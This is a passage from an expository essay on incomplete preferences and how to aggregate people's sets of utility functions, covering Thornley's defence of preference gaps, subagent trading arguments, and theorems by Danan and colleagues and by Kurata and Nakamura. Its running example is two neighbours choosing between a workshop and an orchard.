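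An agent that doesn't look ahead won't know that it missed A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. A farsighted designer might complete the agent's preferences in advance, but this doesn't always help. Suppose choosing B leads to an offer of A+ half the time, and choosing A leads to an offer of an improved part-time job the other half of the time. An agent that picks A with probability p misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is.

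Thornley's reply convincingly defends incomplete preferences, but it doesn't show that they will last. He accepts that an agent might have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences, because filling them wouldn't lead it to choose anything it now considers worse. He calls this a serious limitation of his proposal for AI systems. Each choice under Caprice can also restrict later ones, so an agent may increasingly behave as if its preferences were complete.

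The trading argument is strongest when the subagents are people, though people also have trouble keeping such deals. On an evening that starts with anchovy, David would like his veto back, so John needs some way to hold him to the agreement. The job seeker doesn't need a contract between interesting work and family time. They can choose the plan that leads to A+, which is better on both values.

Hypotheses are even less like trading partners. Wentworth and Lorell note that subagents with different beliefs could bet with each other. Ruth, who expects a flood, and Tom, who doesn't, could both expect to profit from a bet on it. Priya can't make money by betting against herself, even if she imagines each theory taking one side. She still has good reason to choose a plan that scores higher on both theories, but that follows from the unanimity rule and involves no trade.

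### People who each have a utility set

The readings can also apply together. Ruth and Tom might each be torn about the plot, while a planner is unsure what either of them wants. Each neighbour's set may also not fit under a single reading. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) describes people whose preferences are incomplete because they believe several utility functions are reasonable ways to decide. This is a belief about the functions, but it doesn't imply that only one is correct.

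Suppose Ruth still loves the idea of a workshop but has started to worry about the noise. Tom wants an orchard but has begun to think a workshop would be useful. Four utility functions describe their views, and each assigns 0 to doing nothing.

| Function | Workshop | Orchard | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| g | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| h | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| k | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Ruth's set contains f, g and their averages, and Tom's contains h, k and their averages. Neither Ruth nor Tom can rank the workshop against the orchard.

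The generalised theorem of Danan and colleagues covers this case. Under a technical condition that always holds for sets built from finitely many functions, a society that respects everyone's shared rankings must still use weighted sums of the kind Harsanyi found, but each uᵢ now comes from person i's own set. Both the weights and the choice of uᵢ can vary from one member of society's set to another. (If society only has to be indifferent whenever everyone is, it can also add one of a person's functions while subtracting another of the same person's.)

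Society can therefore be more decided than any of its members. A planner whose only function is the average of f and h gives the workshop 8 and the orchard 3. This is consistent with the theorem, because Ruth and Tom share no ranking of the two that the planner must respect. But the planner has ignored g and k, which are also the neighbours' views.

Kurata and Nakamura prevent this by adding the principle that if nobody ranks p at least as high as q, society must not do so either. They prove that, whichever function is picked from each person's set, society's set must then contain a weighted sum of the functions picked. (The proof assumes that every function is higher for some outcome than for another, as all four here are higher for the orchard than for doing nothing.) Any sum of f and h with positive weights favors the workshop, and any such sum of g and k favors the orchard. The planner's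 set must include at least one sum of each kind, so the planner has to leave the workshop and the orchard unranked.

When everyone has the same utility set, this principle and the usual Pareto principle together require society to have that set too. Under the theorem of Danan and colleagues, society could discard utility functions that everyone considers plausible.

The new principle's appeal depends on why people reserve judgement. If Ruth and Tom are torn, a planner who ranked the orchard first would be settling their conflict for them. But Kurata and Nakamura describe people who are unsure of their own tastes. If the planner had good evidence that people like Ruth and Tom nearly always come to love an orchard, the planner could reasonably rank it first, even though neither of them can yet do so.

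Putting f, g, h and k into one set leaves out whose function is whose, and Kurata and Nakamura's principle depends on that. The Pareto principle doesn't, since everyone agrees exactly when all four functions do. Suppose the functions were divided differently, so that Ruth's set is {f, h} and Tom's is {g, k}. Both of Ruth's functions now favor the workshop and both of Tom's favor the orchard, so the two disagree but neither is torn any more. The combined set is the same as before, but Kurata and Nakamura's principle no longer requires the planner to leave the two options unranked.

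Recording acceptable weights separately from people's functions doesn't always solve the problem. Danan and colleagues give an example in which society gives one person a quarter of the weight when using one of that person's functions, and three quarters when using the other. No single list of weights for both functions could describe this.

Suppose the planner heard all four views at a meeting but didn't note who expressed them. The functions average 5 points for the workshop and 5.5 for the orchard, no matter who holds them, so the planner might plant the orchard without asking anything else. Asking Ruth which she prefers would be much better. If she can't say, she and Tom may both need more time, or a chance to find out how noisy a workshop would be. If she immediately picks the workshop, the planner should ask Tom what he would accept in exchange for giving up the orchard.
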